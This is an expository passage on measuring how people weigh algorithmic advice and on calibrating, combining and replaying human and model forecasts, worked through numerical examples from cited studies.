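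Soll and Larrick also worked out when choosing one estimate beats averaging the two. The answer depends on how much the two sources differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to recognise the better one, and how much information the estimates share. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a model's have a standard deviation of 10, with no bias and no correlation. Averaging gives a mean squared error of (400 + 100)/4 = 125. Choosing gives 100 if the person picks the model and 400 if they pick themselves, so it beats averaging only if they pick the model more than about 92% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 175, and the threshold falls to 75%.

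*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* objects that this comparison leaves out a third strategy that people often use, an unequal weighted mean. In the uncorrelated example, the best weights are 0.2 on the person and 0.8 on the model, which reduce the mean squared error to 80. Someone who mistakenly puts 0.35 on the person still gets an error of about 91, so inexact weights can still beat both an even split and a choice between the two.

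Himmelstein's model allows for all of these habits. Each person has one probability of declining the advice and another of adopting it. Otherwise they compromise, giving the advice a weight that varies around their personal average. A planner who declines 40% of the time, adopts 20% of the time and gives the advice a weight of 0.5 the rest of the time has a mean weight of 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40. A planner who always moves 40% of the way toward the advice has the same mean weight. A firm that tells both planners to trust the predictive model more should expect them to change in different ways.

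How people combine estimates also depends on whether one of them is theirs. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both situations. In Yaniv (2012), people who had no opinion before seeing those of others weighted the opinions evenly, and were more accurate but less confident than people who already had one. A firm that asks people for a first estimate before showing them the model's number may therefore measure a lower weight on that number than people would give it if they saw it straight away.

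### Constant advice weighting

A manager who moves 40% of the way every time is consistent, but consistency is a fault if the manager knows something important about one product and nothing special about the next. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people tend to make this mistake. They call it naive advice weighting. The person's final prediction is

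final prediction = (1 − w) × own prediction + w × algorithm's prediction

with the same w in every case, regardless of whether the person has valuable private information.

Suppose the model forecasts 1,000 units for each of two products and the manager forecasts 1,400 for each. For the first product, the manager knows of a promotion that the model does not include, and sales are 1,400. For the second, the manager is guessing, and sales are 1,000. With w = 0.5, the final forecast is 1,200 for both products, and each error is 200. The manager relied on the model too much for the first product and too little for the second. Any other constant weight would give the same average error, because the two errors are 400w and 400(1 − w), which always add up to 400. Using the manager's forecast for the first product and the model's for the second would have given no error.

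In the first experiment, participants recruited online predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a bias towards constant weighting and estimated that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told participants which variables the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and the error fell by 25%. Knowing the variables can help people avoid double-counting information the model already includes.

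The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 includes a third experiment, in which the researchers tried to get participants to stop weighting and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%. These percentages do not transfer directly to a firm, because how much constant weighting increases error depends on how often people have extra information and how useful it is. The researchers set both when they designed the task.

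*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar remedy based on theory. People are asked how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of being asked for their own forecast. Suppose the manager's 1,400 consists of 1,150 for ordinary demand and 250 for the promotion. If the model is better at ordinary demand, the right answer is the model's 1,000 plus 250, or 1,250. An even average gives 1,200, which is close only by luck, because it includes half of the promotion's effect and half of the manager's error about ordinary demand. The paper proves, for stylised models in which people make random errors, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for the forecast.

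A firm can test its own staff for constant weighting by varying the mix of cases they receive. Some planners receive only products they have extra information about, others receive only products they have no extra information about, and a third group receives both kinds. For each person in the third group, the validator computes the weight on advice separately for the two kinds of product. If the weights are 0.2 with extra information and 0.9 without, the planner can tell the cases apart. If both weights are near 0.5, the planner either can't tell them apart or doesn't try. The two unmixed groups show whether people adopt a sensible weight when every case calls for the same one. If they do, the difficulty is in switching between cases, and labelling each product with what the model has left out might be enough to correct it.

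### Comparing rival descriptions

Rules other than constant weighting and choosing may also describe how people decide. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz compared radiologists with a benchmark of correct probabilistic reasoning, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the correlation between the two, which arises when both rely on the same signs in the image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model in which a person likewise combines private information with an AI recommendation imperfectly. In this model, the benefit depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

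A case in which the radiologist and the AI agree can distinguish these descriptions from averaging. Suppose the chance of disease is 50% beforehand, and the radiologist's own estimate and the AI's are both 80%. Each estimate reflects evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.

- If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 16 to 1, which is 94%.
- If they are the same evidence seen twice, the right answer is still 80%.
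- A radiologist who ignores the overlap, but gives the AI's evidence half weight, multiplies the odds by 4 and then by 2, and arrives at 89%.
- A radiologist who averages stays at 80%.

Weight on advice cannot distinguish any of these, because the formula divides by the gap between the person's first estimate and the model's prediction, which here is zero. A validator who discards cases with small gaps before examining them loses some of the most informative ones.

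To compare the candidates, the validator fits each one to each person separately, on perhaps 30 of their 40 cases, and then predicts the other ten. This requires many cases from each person. If someone adopts the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise, the standard error of their mean weight on the advice is 0.35 with two cases and 0.08 with 40. Liu and Sinchaisri had two rounds per person for each source, so they estimated weights only for the whole group.

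The measure of success needs some care too. Suppose the gap is 100 in each of the ten held-out cases. The planner stays put in five, moves the full 100 in four and moves 50 in one. A constant weight of 0.5 gives a prediction of 50 every time and is off by 45 on average. If the planner is a chooser, the best single prediction is 0, which is also off by 45. Average error therefore cannot decide between the two descriptions. But each description also gives a probability to every kind of response:

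| Response | Planner chooses | Planner uses a constant weight of 0.5, with some noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Moves part of the way | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Adopts the advice | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The ten observed responses have probability 0.45⁹ × 0.10 under the first description and 0.05⁹ × 0.90 under the second, so they are 43 million times more probable under the first. Because the validator fixed these probabilities before looking at the ten cases, a more flexible description could not gain an advantage by being fitted to them.

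The validator should choose what to hold out based on the claim being tested. Holding out cases tests whether the description will work for the same planners next month. The validator has to hold out whole people to test predictions about new planners, and a whole screen design to test predictions about a new screen. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) passed a test of this harder kind in a study of fact-checking. Their summary of how people responded to AI accurately predicted the performance of collaboration policies that they had not used to build it. They attributed people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI, which would give a firm a reason to work on reducing overconfidence.

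A description of how people decide can predict their average decision well even if it predicts individual decisions badly. Liu and Sinchaisri ran rounds in which participants received one recommendation from the city's system and one from a personal assistant. They set the city's recommendation to miss the true outcome by the same amount as the assistant's, in the opposite direction. If the outcome was 500 and the assistant gave 560, the city's system gave 440. People who averaged the two recommendations and dropped their own estimate would have had no error. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the city's advice was not adjusted, but the difference could be due to chance. In earlier rounds with two sources, participants had given their own first estimate about a third of the weight, so an error of zero was unlikely.

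When the researchers applied those earlier weights to the new rounds, they got a predicted error of 22.2, close to the actual 24.9. Yet the predicted forecasts differed from the ones people made by 30.2 units on average, more than the actual error. The fitted weights were good enough to estimate overall accuracy, but a firm could not use them to predict what a particular manager would do about a particular grant.

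Before trusting any of these comparisons, the validator should test the analysis on simulated data for which the right answer is known. The validator writes a short program that uses the real first estimates and model predictions to generate final estimates for 200 imaginary constant weighters and 200 imaginary choosers, with a realistic amount of noise, and then runs the whole analysis on the result. If the analysis labels 70 of the 200 constant weighters as choosers, then finding that 35% of the staff are choosers is not evidence that any of them are, because the analysis would be expected to give that result even if they were all constant weighters.

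A coarse answer scale can make such a check fail. Green and Chen's participants answered in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers rounded the algorithm's estimate in the same way. When a participant's own estimate differed from the algorithm's by ten points, there was no answer in between, so someone who wanted to compromise had to give one of the two estimates, just like someone who meant to choose between them. Simulated answers with the same rounding would reveal the problem, and a finer scale would remove most of it.

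### When no first estimate exists

Many organisations log the model's output and the final decision, but not the person's judgement before seeing the output. These logs are not enough to calculate one person's weight on advice, though there are indirect ways to estimate reliance.

One way to replace a missing first estimate is to use other people's estimates. In the conditions where Green and Chen did not ask for a first estimate, they used the average prediction that a separate, unaided group made for the same case. If the unaided average is 40%, the algorithm predicts 60% and a participant answers 50%, the weight on the algorithm's prediction is 0.5. But that participant might have answered 50% without seeing the algorithm's prediction. Differences between people's own unaided estimates and the group average tend to cancel out across many people randomly assigned to the groups, but the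 weight is a poor guide to how any individual decided.

Yes-or-no decisions need a different calculation. Let q be the share of cases in which people would give the model's answer without seeing it, and m the share in which they give it after seeing it. If people who would have disagreed switch to the model's answer a fraction r of the time, and nobody switches away from it, then

m = q + r(1 − q), so r = (m − q)/(1 − q)

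With q = 0.70 and m = 0.85, r is 0.5. People gave the model's answer in 85% of cases, but they followed it in only half of the cases where it could have changed their answer. The estimate depends heavily on q. If q were really 0.60 because the logged cases were harder than those used to measure unaided judgement, r would be 0.625.

Cognitive models extend this idea by treating a person's unaided answer as a hidden quantity. They estimate it from the person's skill and the difficulty of the case, then infer from the final answers how often the person followed the advice. A recent example is *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026), which estimates both how readily a user accepts an assistant's suggestions and what the user does after rejecting one. The method assumes a form for this behaviour and does not need earlier data on the user. The paper also tests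 how well the assistance works when the estimates are wrong, as any firm using an inferred weight should do.

An inferred description of how people decide can also guide an AI's design. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) fitted a model to data from thousands of interactions to predict when people use or ignore advice, then changed the AI's reported confidence so that people would respond to it better. If the model is wrong, or people's behaviour changes once they get used to the new numbers, the altered confidence could mislead them. A description used this way must therefore predict how people respond to a change, which is a stronger requirement than fitting past data.

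### Whether people can judge the model and themselves

A rule that lets people override a model depends on their having some idea of when the model is wrong. Green and Chen tested this by asking 1,156 people to estimate whether defendants would break the terms of release and 732 people to estimate whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases drawn from a set of 300. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in their decisions on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who had seen the algorithm rated its accuracy on the same scale.

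People who rated themselves as more confident did not perform better in any condition, and they performed worse in two of the loan conditions. People who had seen more accurate predictions did not rate the algorithm as more accurate in any condition, and in three they rated it as less accurate. Green and Chen also tested whether the algorithm influenced people more when its prediction was better, using five ways of presenting the algorithm in each of two settings. This happened in only one of the ten conditions, where loan participants saw an explanation. In three conditions, the algorithm influenced people more when its prediction was worse, and in the other six there was no relationship.

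Some of this result comes from the design. Everyone saw the same algorithm, so its measured accuracy varied only because people received different sets of 40 cases, which left little variation to detect. Most participants also never learned the outcomes. Those who got feedback after every case were no better at judging accuracy than people who saw the algorithm without feedback, and they made worse predictions. Many of them started answering 0% or 100%, as though each outcome had shown what the probability should have been.

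The participants were laypeople, and a loan officer who has seen years of outcomes may do better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, which would support this. But until a firm has tested its own staff, it should not use their confidence to decide whether they or the model make the final decision. The test needs only a confidence rating after each decision and the eventual outcome. If decisions rated 5 are right no more often than those rated 2, the rule should not use the ratings.

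### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Recruiting forty loan officers is expensive, so a firm could have a language model play the role instead, a thousand times in an afternoon. The firm would give it each case, ask for a first estimate, show it the credit model's score and ask for a final one. This is particularly attractive for comparing many versions of a screen. Agarwal and Moehring's result is encouraging for simulation in general, because it shows that a model of people's responses can predict the results of policies that nobody has tried. But they built their model from the behaviour of people doing the task, whereas a language model with only a job description in its prompt has no such data to work from.

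Running one prompt a thousand times does not simulate a thousand different people. In some rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants could type a short code to see a personal assistant's recommendation. When the code had four characters, they did so in 50.7% of rounds. If each of the 69 participants had done so with that probability, independently in each of two rounds, about 17 would never have seen the recommendation, 34 would have seen it once and 18 twice. The actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29. Separate runs of a language model with a single prompt would tend to produce something like the 17, 34 and 18 split even if their overall rate were right, because nothing makes one simulated participant consistently different from another. Adding invented biographies would create differences, but not necessarily the ones that exist among the firm's staff.

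The firm can test a language model as a description of its staff in the same way it tests any other description. It collects decisions from perhaps thirty officers, gives the language model the same cases, and checks whether the language model reproduces the spread of the officers' weights as well as their mean, including the clusters at 0 and 1. It then changes the screen for both and checks whether the language model's decisions shift as the officers' do. The firm should use its own data, because a language model that reproduces a published experiment may have had the result in its training text.

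The simulated officers also need a simpler baseline for comparison. Himmelstein's description, which uses a few numbers for each person, takes almost no computation once the firm has the thirty officers' data, and anyone can inspect it. A language model is worth using if it predicts held-out officers better than that description does, most plausibly where the wording of an explanation matters and a formula can't represent it. Even without this comparison, simulated officers are useful for finding confusing instructions and errors in the analysis code before the real officers take part.

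## Checking the calibration of the model, the person and the combination

A firm can know exactly how its staff respond to a model's score and still make bad decisions if the score is badly calibrated. The validator therefore compares stated probabilities with outcomes for the model and for the people, and then for the rule's combined figure.

### Measuring calibration

The validator sorts past cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. In each bin, the average score should match the share of cases that turned out positive. Plotting the observed share against the average score gives the reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal if calibration is perfect.

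| Average score | Scans | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 200 | 35% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 80% |

This model is overconfident because its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is six percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent:

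Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The clinic's model has a Brier score of 0.21, and a model that gave every scan 0.5 would have 0.25. If all the scores in a bin are equal, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts. Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, pₖ their score, oₖ the share that turned out positive and ō the base rate:

Brier = ō(1 − ō) + Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)²

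For the clinic, the Brier score is 0.25 + 0.005 − 0.045 = 0.21. The 0.25 depends only on the base rate. The 0.005 is the calibration error, which the literature confusingly calls reliability, although a low value is good. The 0.045 is the resolution, which measures how well the scores separate sick from healthy patients. Perfect calibration would therefore improve this model's Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.205. A validator who looks at the Brier score alone can mistake a gain in resolution for a gain in calibration. They can also mistake a gain in calibration for a gain in resolution, because a model that gives every patient the base rate has perfect calibration but no resolution.

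The slope of the reliability curve comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the scores, with both sides expressed as log-odds, so that logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(chance of disease) = a + b · logit(p)

A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and the clinic's slope is about 0.65. To check whether scores are too high or too low overall, the validator fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept. Statisticians call this calibration-in-the-large.

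A model can have a calibration slope of 1, the ideal value, and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is well calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have a disease, and is then used in a screening programme where 5% of people have it. If the sick and the healthy otherwise look the same as before, everyone's odds of disease should be multiplied by 0.21, so a score of 0.8 should now be 0.46. The slope is still 1, and only the intercept, which is −1.56 instead of 0, shows the problem. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) reviewed 33 validation papers and found that 17 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

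*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends the calibration plot and slope, calibration-in-the-large and the ratio of observed to expected events, all with confidence intervals. It advises against the traditional Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives a single p-value. That value depends on the number of cases and how the analyst groups them, and it doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

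### How many cases it takes

If 100 cases have a score of 0.8 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the share that turns out positive has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. An observed share from about 72% to 88% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. Halving the standard error takes 400 cases with that score.

A person who has judged 100 cases, spread evenly over five bins, has only 20 in each, and the standard error at 0.8 rises to nine percentage points. Chance also inflates the total calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated person would have an expected error of about 0.009 on 100 judgements, because the gaps are squared and so cannot cancel out. Comparing one person with 100 judgements to another with 1,000 therefore favours the second, even if both are equally well calibrated.

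The slope uses all the cases at once, so it needs fewer of them. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives a formula for the slope's standard error when the model is well calibrated. If scores are spread as in the clinic's table, the standard error is about 0.07 for 1,000 scans and 0.21 for 100. A slope of 0.65 would therefore be strong evidence of overconfidence with 1,000 scans, but could be due to chance with 100.

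### Recalibrating on local data

The regression that measures miscalibration can also correct it. The clinic replaces each score with the probability from the fitted line, which turns 0.90 into 0.81 and 0.70 into 0.63. It fits the line on one set of scans and checks the new scores on later ones, because a correction will always look good on the data used to fit it. With few local cases, adjusting only the intercept is safer, and this is often enough when the base rate is the main thing that has changed.

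Recalibration with a positive slope keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't make the model better at separating sick from healthy. But it does change which cases a rule with fixed cut-offs leaves to the software. If the clinic's software decides every scan with a score above 0.90, then after recalibration it decides only those with an original score above about 0.97, and the radiologists have more scans to read. The validator has to recompute their workload and perhaps choose the cut-offs again.

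A score can be well calibrated over all cases but wrong for groups within them. Suppose 400 scans have a score of 0.8 and 320 of those patients have the disease, so the score is correct overall. If the disease is present in 140 of the 200 patients scanned on an old machine and 180 of the 200 scanned on a new one, the score is ten points too high for the old machine and ten points too low for the new one. With only 20 scans from each machine, the same difference could easily be chance, and someone who checks enough groups will almost always find one that looks bad. The validator should therefore choose the groups before looking at the results.

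*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases. A predictor that is calibrated under several groupings at once is multicalibrated.

### Two calibrated inputs and one miscalibrated average

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless one forecast gets all the weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays closer to the middle than the evidence warrants.

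In a small example, half of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor and a model each give every patient a probability of disease of either 0.8 or 0.2. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

| Judgements | Patients | Average | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 0.80 | 94% |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 320 | 0.50 | 50% |
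| Both 0.2 | 340 | 0.20 | 6% |

The 94% is 16/17, the same figure as in the earlier example of a radiologist and an AI with independent evidence. The average does not reflect that the doctor and the model have confirmed each other.

If the model and the person use the same information, they both give 0.8 to 500 patients, and 0.8 remains the correct combined probability. If they share their information on half the patients and judge the rest independently, both give 0.8 to 420 patients, and 86% of those have the disease. The correct rule therefore depends on how much their information overlaps, which the validator has to measure because the two predictions alone don't reveal it. The validator can do this directly by taking stored cases in which both gave about 0.8 without seeing each other's judgement, and counting the positives. A hundred such cases are enough to distinguish 94% from 80%,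 but not 86% from 80%.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then correct the average. Their beta-transformed linear pool is

combined probability = B(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1 with two parameters. If both parameters are 1, the average stays as it is. If both are 3, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.94, 0.5 into 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.06, which is almost exactly what the independent doctor and model need. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the method also works for inputs that are not calibrated to begin with, and maximum likelihood can estimate the weights and the curve together. The firm needs enough past cases with known outcomes to fit them.

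*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes another remedy, which is to drop the most extreme forecasts before averaging. This suits a crowd of forecasters but can't be applied to just one person and one model.

Multiplying the evidence has the opposite weakness. Nalisnick and colleagues studied a multiplication rule that needs only a yes or no from the person. It multiplies the model's probability for each answer by how likely the person would be to respond as they did if that answer were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule assumes that the person and the model make errors independently of each other, given the true answer. If the model has already used all the information in an image and gives a probability of 0.8, a doctor who looks at the same image and is right 80% of the time adds nothing, but the rule still raises the probability to 0.94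 when the doctor agrees.

This leads to the odd prediction that improving a model's calibration can make the combination worse. Nalisnick and colleagues tested it on 28,997 human classifications of photographs, varying how well calibrated the model was. The best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. It did in a second test on images of skin lesions, where the model saw only the image and a simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. A firm should therefore find out what its staff know that the model does not before it pays for better calibration to improve the combined forecast.

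Deferral avoids the pooling problem because each answer comes from one party, but the rule needs a good estimate of when the person is more likely to be right. For example, a model might be right on 75% of a group of scans that it does not distinguish, whether or not the patient's history is informative. Radiologists might be right on 90% of the scans with an informative history and 50% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, radiologists average 70%, so a rule based on the image alone leaves every scan to the model and gets 75% right. A rule that also used the history could send the scans with an informative history to radiologists and get 82.5% right, which no calibration on the image alone can achieve.

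### Confidence as an input

A rule that records only "disease" or "no disease" treats a radiologist who is 55% sure the same as one who is 95% sure. Asking radiologists how confident they are recovers some of the lost information.

People should state their confidence for each case before they see the model's score, either as a probability or on a short scale such as low, medium and high. They need no training to use the scale, and the validator can convert each rating into a probability by counting how often answers with that rating are right. Where staff give probabilities, a payment tied to the Brier score rewards them for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

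People can report their probabilities honestly and still be badly calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 online novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. In the first phase they were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The average slope was about 0.28, so when a person with that slope said 95%, the true chance was nearer 70%. This happened even though the novices saw the correct answer after each judgement. Earlier studies had also found that neither such feedback nor payment by a scoring rule improves calibration, so a firm should expect to correct its staff's stated confidence by calculation. The paper cites work suggesting that such a correction often requires 100 or more judgements from each person.

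The correction matters because errors in confidence grow when a rule multiplies evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, a person's stated confidence of 95% and an independent model score of 0.8 combine to 99%. If the person is right only 70% of the time when they state 95%, the combined figure should be 90%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built the best-known method for combining judgements of this kind. They asked 145 people to classify distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high, and ran five image-recognition models on the same photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues later reused these classifications. The method assumes that the person and the model each have a hidden score for every category, and that the scores tend to be higher for the correct one. The model's probabilities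 show its scores fairly directly, but the method has to infer the person's scores from one label and one confidence rating. It uses photographs with known answers to estimate how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated, and then infers the answers for the rest.

The hidden scores of a person and a model had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two models. This lower correlation is why a model could be a better partner for a person than a second person was, even when the model was less accurate. However, the mixed pair beat both the pair of people and the pair of models only when the person and the model were about equally accurate.

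On the most distorted photographs, a combination that used the model's confidence but not the person's was right 70.7% of the time. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 72.2%, and also correcting for typical errors in each category raised it to 74.8%. On the least distorted photographs, adding the person's confidence without that correction raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Green and Chen found that confidence did not predict performance, but they asked for one rating after 40 cases. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a rating on every photograph and found that accuracy rose with stated confidence. A firm that wants to use confidence should collect it for each case.

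*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) simplified the Bayesian method by replacing its hidden scores with a regression that handles any number of people and models. The regression combined people with language models more effectively, but it still needs higher confidence to go with higher accuracy.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated, which leaves less to gain from combining them. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.985, and the mean squared error was 0.514 for the people and 0.453 for the language model. Optimally recalibrating the people's forecasts alone cut their error to 0.154, and adding the language model's forecasts left it at 0.154. A validator who had compared the combination only with the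 raw human forecasts would have credited the language model with an improvement that came entirely from recalibration.

### Whether to show people the calibrated score

When the model advises a person, the firm also has to choose which number to show them. Several researchers have questioned the obvious choice, the calibrated score.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* challenges the idea that the confidence shown to people should be calibrated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou fitted a model of how people use advice, which implied that people barely respond to advice given with low confidence. They therefore overstated the confidence of the advice by pushing every score away from 0.5. If the push is one unit of log-odds, for example, an original score of 0.60 appears as 0.80. They then randomly gave new participants either the original or the altered advice on four tasks,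 such as dating paintings and recognising cities. The altered advice improved the accuracy of participants' final answers on nearly all of the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the altered advice for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

The "AI" in these experiments was the average answer of earlier participants, and on every task it was more accurate than the people it advised. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time and they were right 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Where staff are better than the model, the same exaggeration would probably do harm.

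The other objection is that users learn to discount exaggerated advice. If staff find that cases marked 0.80 turn out positive 60% of the time, they may start to read 0.80 as 0.60. The firm then loses the benefit of exaggerating, and its staff will also discount the next model, even if that model is well calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues could not test this in their experiments, because participants got no feedback on individual questions. They also warn that the method can mislead users and is not ready for practical use.

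Some evidence suggests that discounting would be slow. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. Slow discounting would still be a problem for the firm, because the participants with the overconfident AI misused its advice, by following it when it was wrong, at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for a calibrated AI.

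Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, criticise the calibrated score for a different reason. They assume that a sensible person who would treat a patient would still do so if the model's confidence or their own were higher. They prove that a perfectly calibrated score can make it impossible for such a person to decide well. In this artificial example, each cell shows how many of 100 patients have the disease.

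| Doctor's own confidence | Model score 0.4 | Model score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 80 |
| High | 70 | 40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients scored 0.4 and 120 of the 200 scored 0.6 have the disease. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 45% of patients have the disease when it is low and 55% when it is high. The best policy treats patients scored 0.6 when the doctor's confidence is low, of whom 80 out of 100 are ill, and patients scored 0.4 when it is high, of whom 70 out of 100 are ill. This policy is right for 300 of the 400 patients. But a doctor who treats patients scored 0.6 when their confidence is low will also treat them when it is high, although only 40 of those 100 patients are ill. Such a doctor can be right for at most 280 patients.

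The largest reversal of this kind, here from 80% to 40%, is the maximum alignment error. If it is zero, some policy that rises with both confidences is as good as any policy based on them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration with respect to the person's confidence removes the reversals. In the example, the screen would show 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for the four groups. Multicalibration needs more data, because four levels of human confidence and five bins of model score make 20 cells, and 100 cases in each means 2,000 cases. The new score already includes the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who averages the two counts that opinion twice.

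*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) later tested the idea on 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, stated their confidence, saw the AI's confidence and could then change their guess. In the first three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. The maximum alignment errors were 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20. Players whose first guess was not the best one available switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

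Those groups also saw different evidence, so alignment alone may not explain the difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group, but with a score the researchers had realigned using data from another 302 players. The maximum error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the best colour about two points more often. The evidence of improvement was strong for players whose first guess was good but weak for those whose first guess was poor. A two-point gain may be worthwhile in a large operation, but changing the display is unlikely to produce a gain of 15 points.

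Seeing a model's scores can also change how people judge without them. In the second phase of the white-blood-cell experiment, participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. All three groups then judged cells without the AI. Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its slope rising from 0.29 to 0.55. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, so the cautious-probability group seems to have learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells were difficult. The participants were novices tested within a single session, and the effect may not last.

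People made better decisions when the advice on the screen overstated the model's confidence, but their calibration after the advice was removed improved when that confidence had been understated. A firm therefore has to decide which effect it wants before it alters a score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* argues that any change to the score should be explicit and that the calibrated probability should remain available. A firm that uses its staff's confidence as an input also has to measure their calibration again after changing the display, because a correction fitted to their earlier confidence ratings may no longer apply.

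## Replaying the rule on past decisions

To replay a rule, an analyst takes old cases that the model and several people judged separately, applies the rule to their answers and counts how often the result is right. This takes little more than the analyst's time and puts no live decisions at risk.

### How to run a replay

Staff must have made the stored judgements without seeing the model's score. If they saw it first, they will have agreed with it more often than they would have alone, and replaying the tie-break rule will underestimate how many second opinions it would require. The cases also need known outcomes, which workplace records often lack.

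Suppose five doctors have read the same scan of a patient who has the disease, and three reported disease while two missed it. Any of the five could have been the first reader and any of the other four the tie-breaker, which makes 20 ordered pairs. If the model reported disease, the tie-break rule fails only when both doctors in the pair missed it. That happens in 2 of the 20 pairs, so the rule scores 90% on this scan. If the model missed the disease, the rule succeeds only when both doctors reported it, which happens in 6 pairs, or 30%. The validator averages these scores over all scans. Because every pair is used, the result doesn't depend on who happened to read first. The validator leaves out pairs in which a doctor would be their own tie-breaker, because including them would wrongly lower the 90% to 84%.

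If 20 dermatologists each judge 24 images, pairing the dermatologists turns their 480 judgements into 9,120 replayed decisions, but the evidence still comes from only 20 people and 24 images. To estimate how much the result could vary by chance, the validator draws 20 dermatologists at random from the 20, allowing repeats, draws 24 images in the same way, and runs the whole replay again. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval. Redrawing only the images would ignore how the result could change if the clinic employed different dermatologists.

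A deferral rule, unlike a tie-break rule, has thresholds to tune, and the validator has to choose them on one set of cases and score them on another. Related cases belong in the same set. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They kept questions from the same conversation together, because otherwise a threshold chosen on some of them could get an inflated score on the rest.

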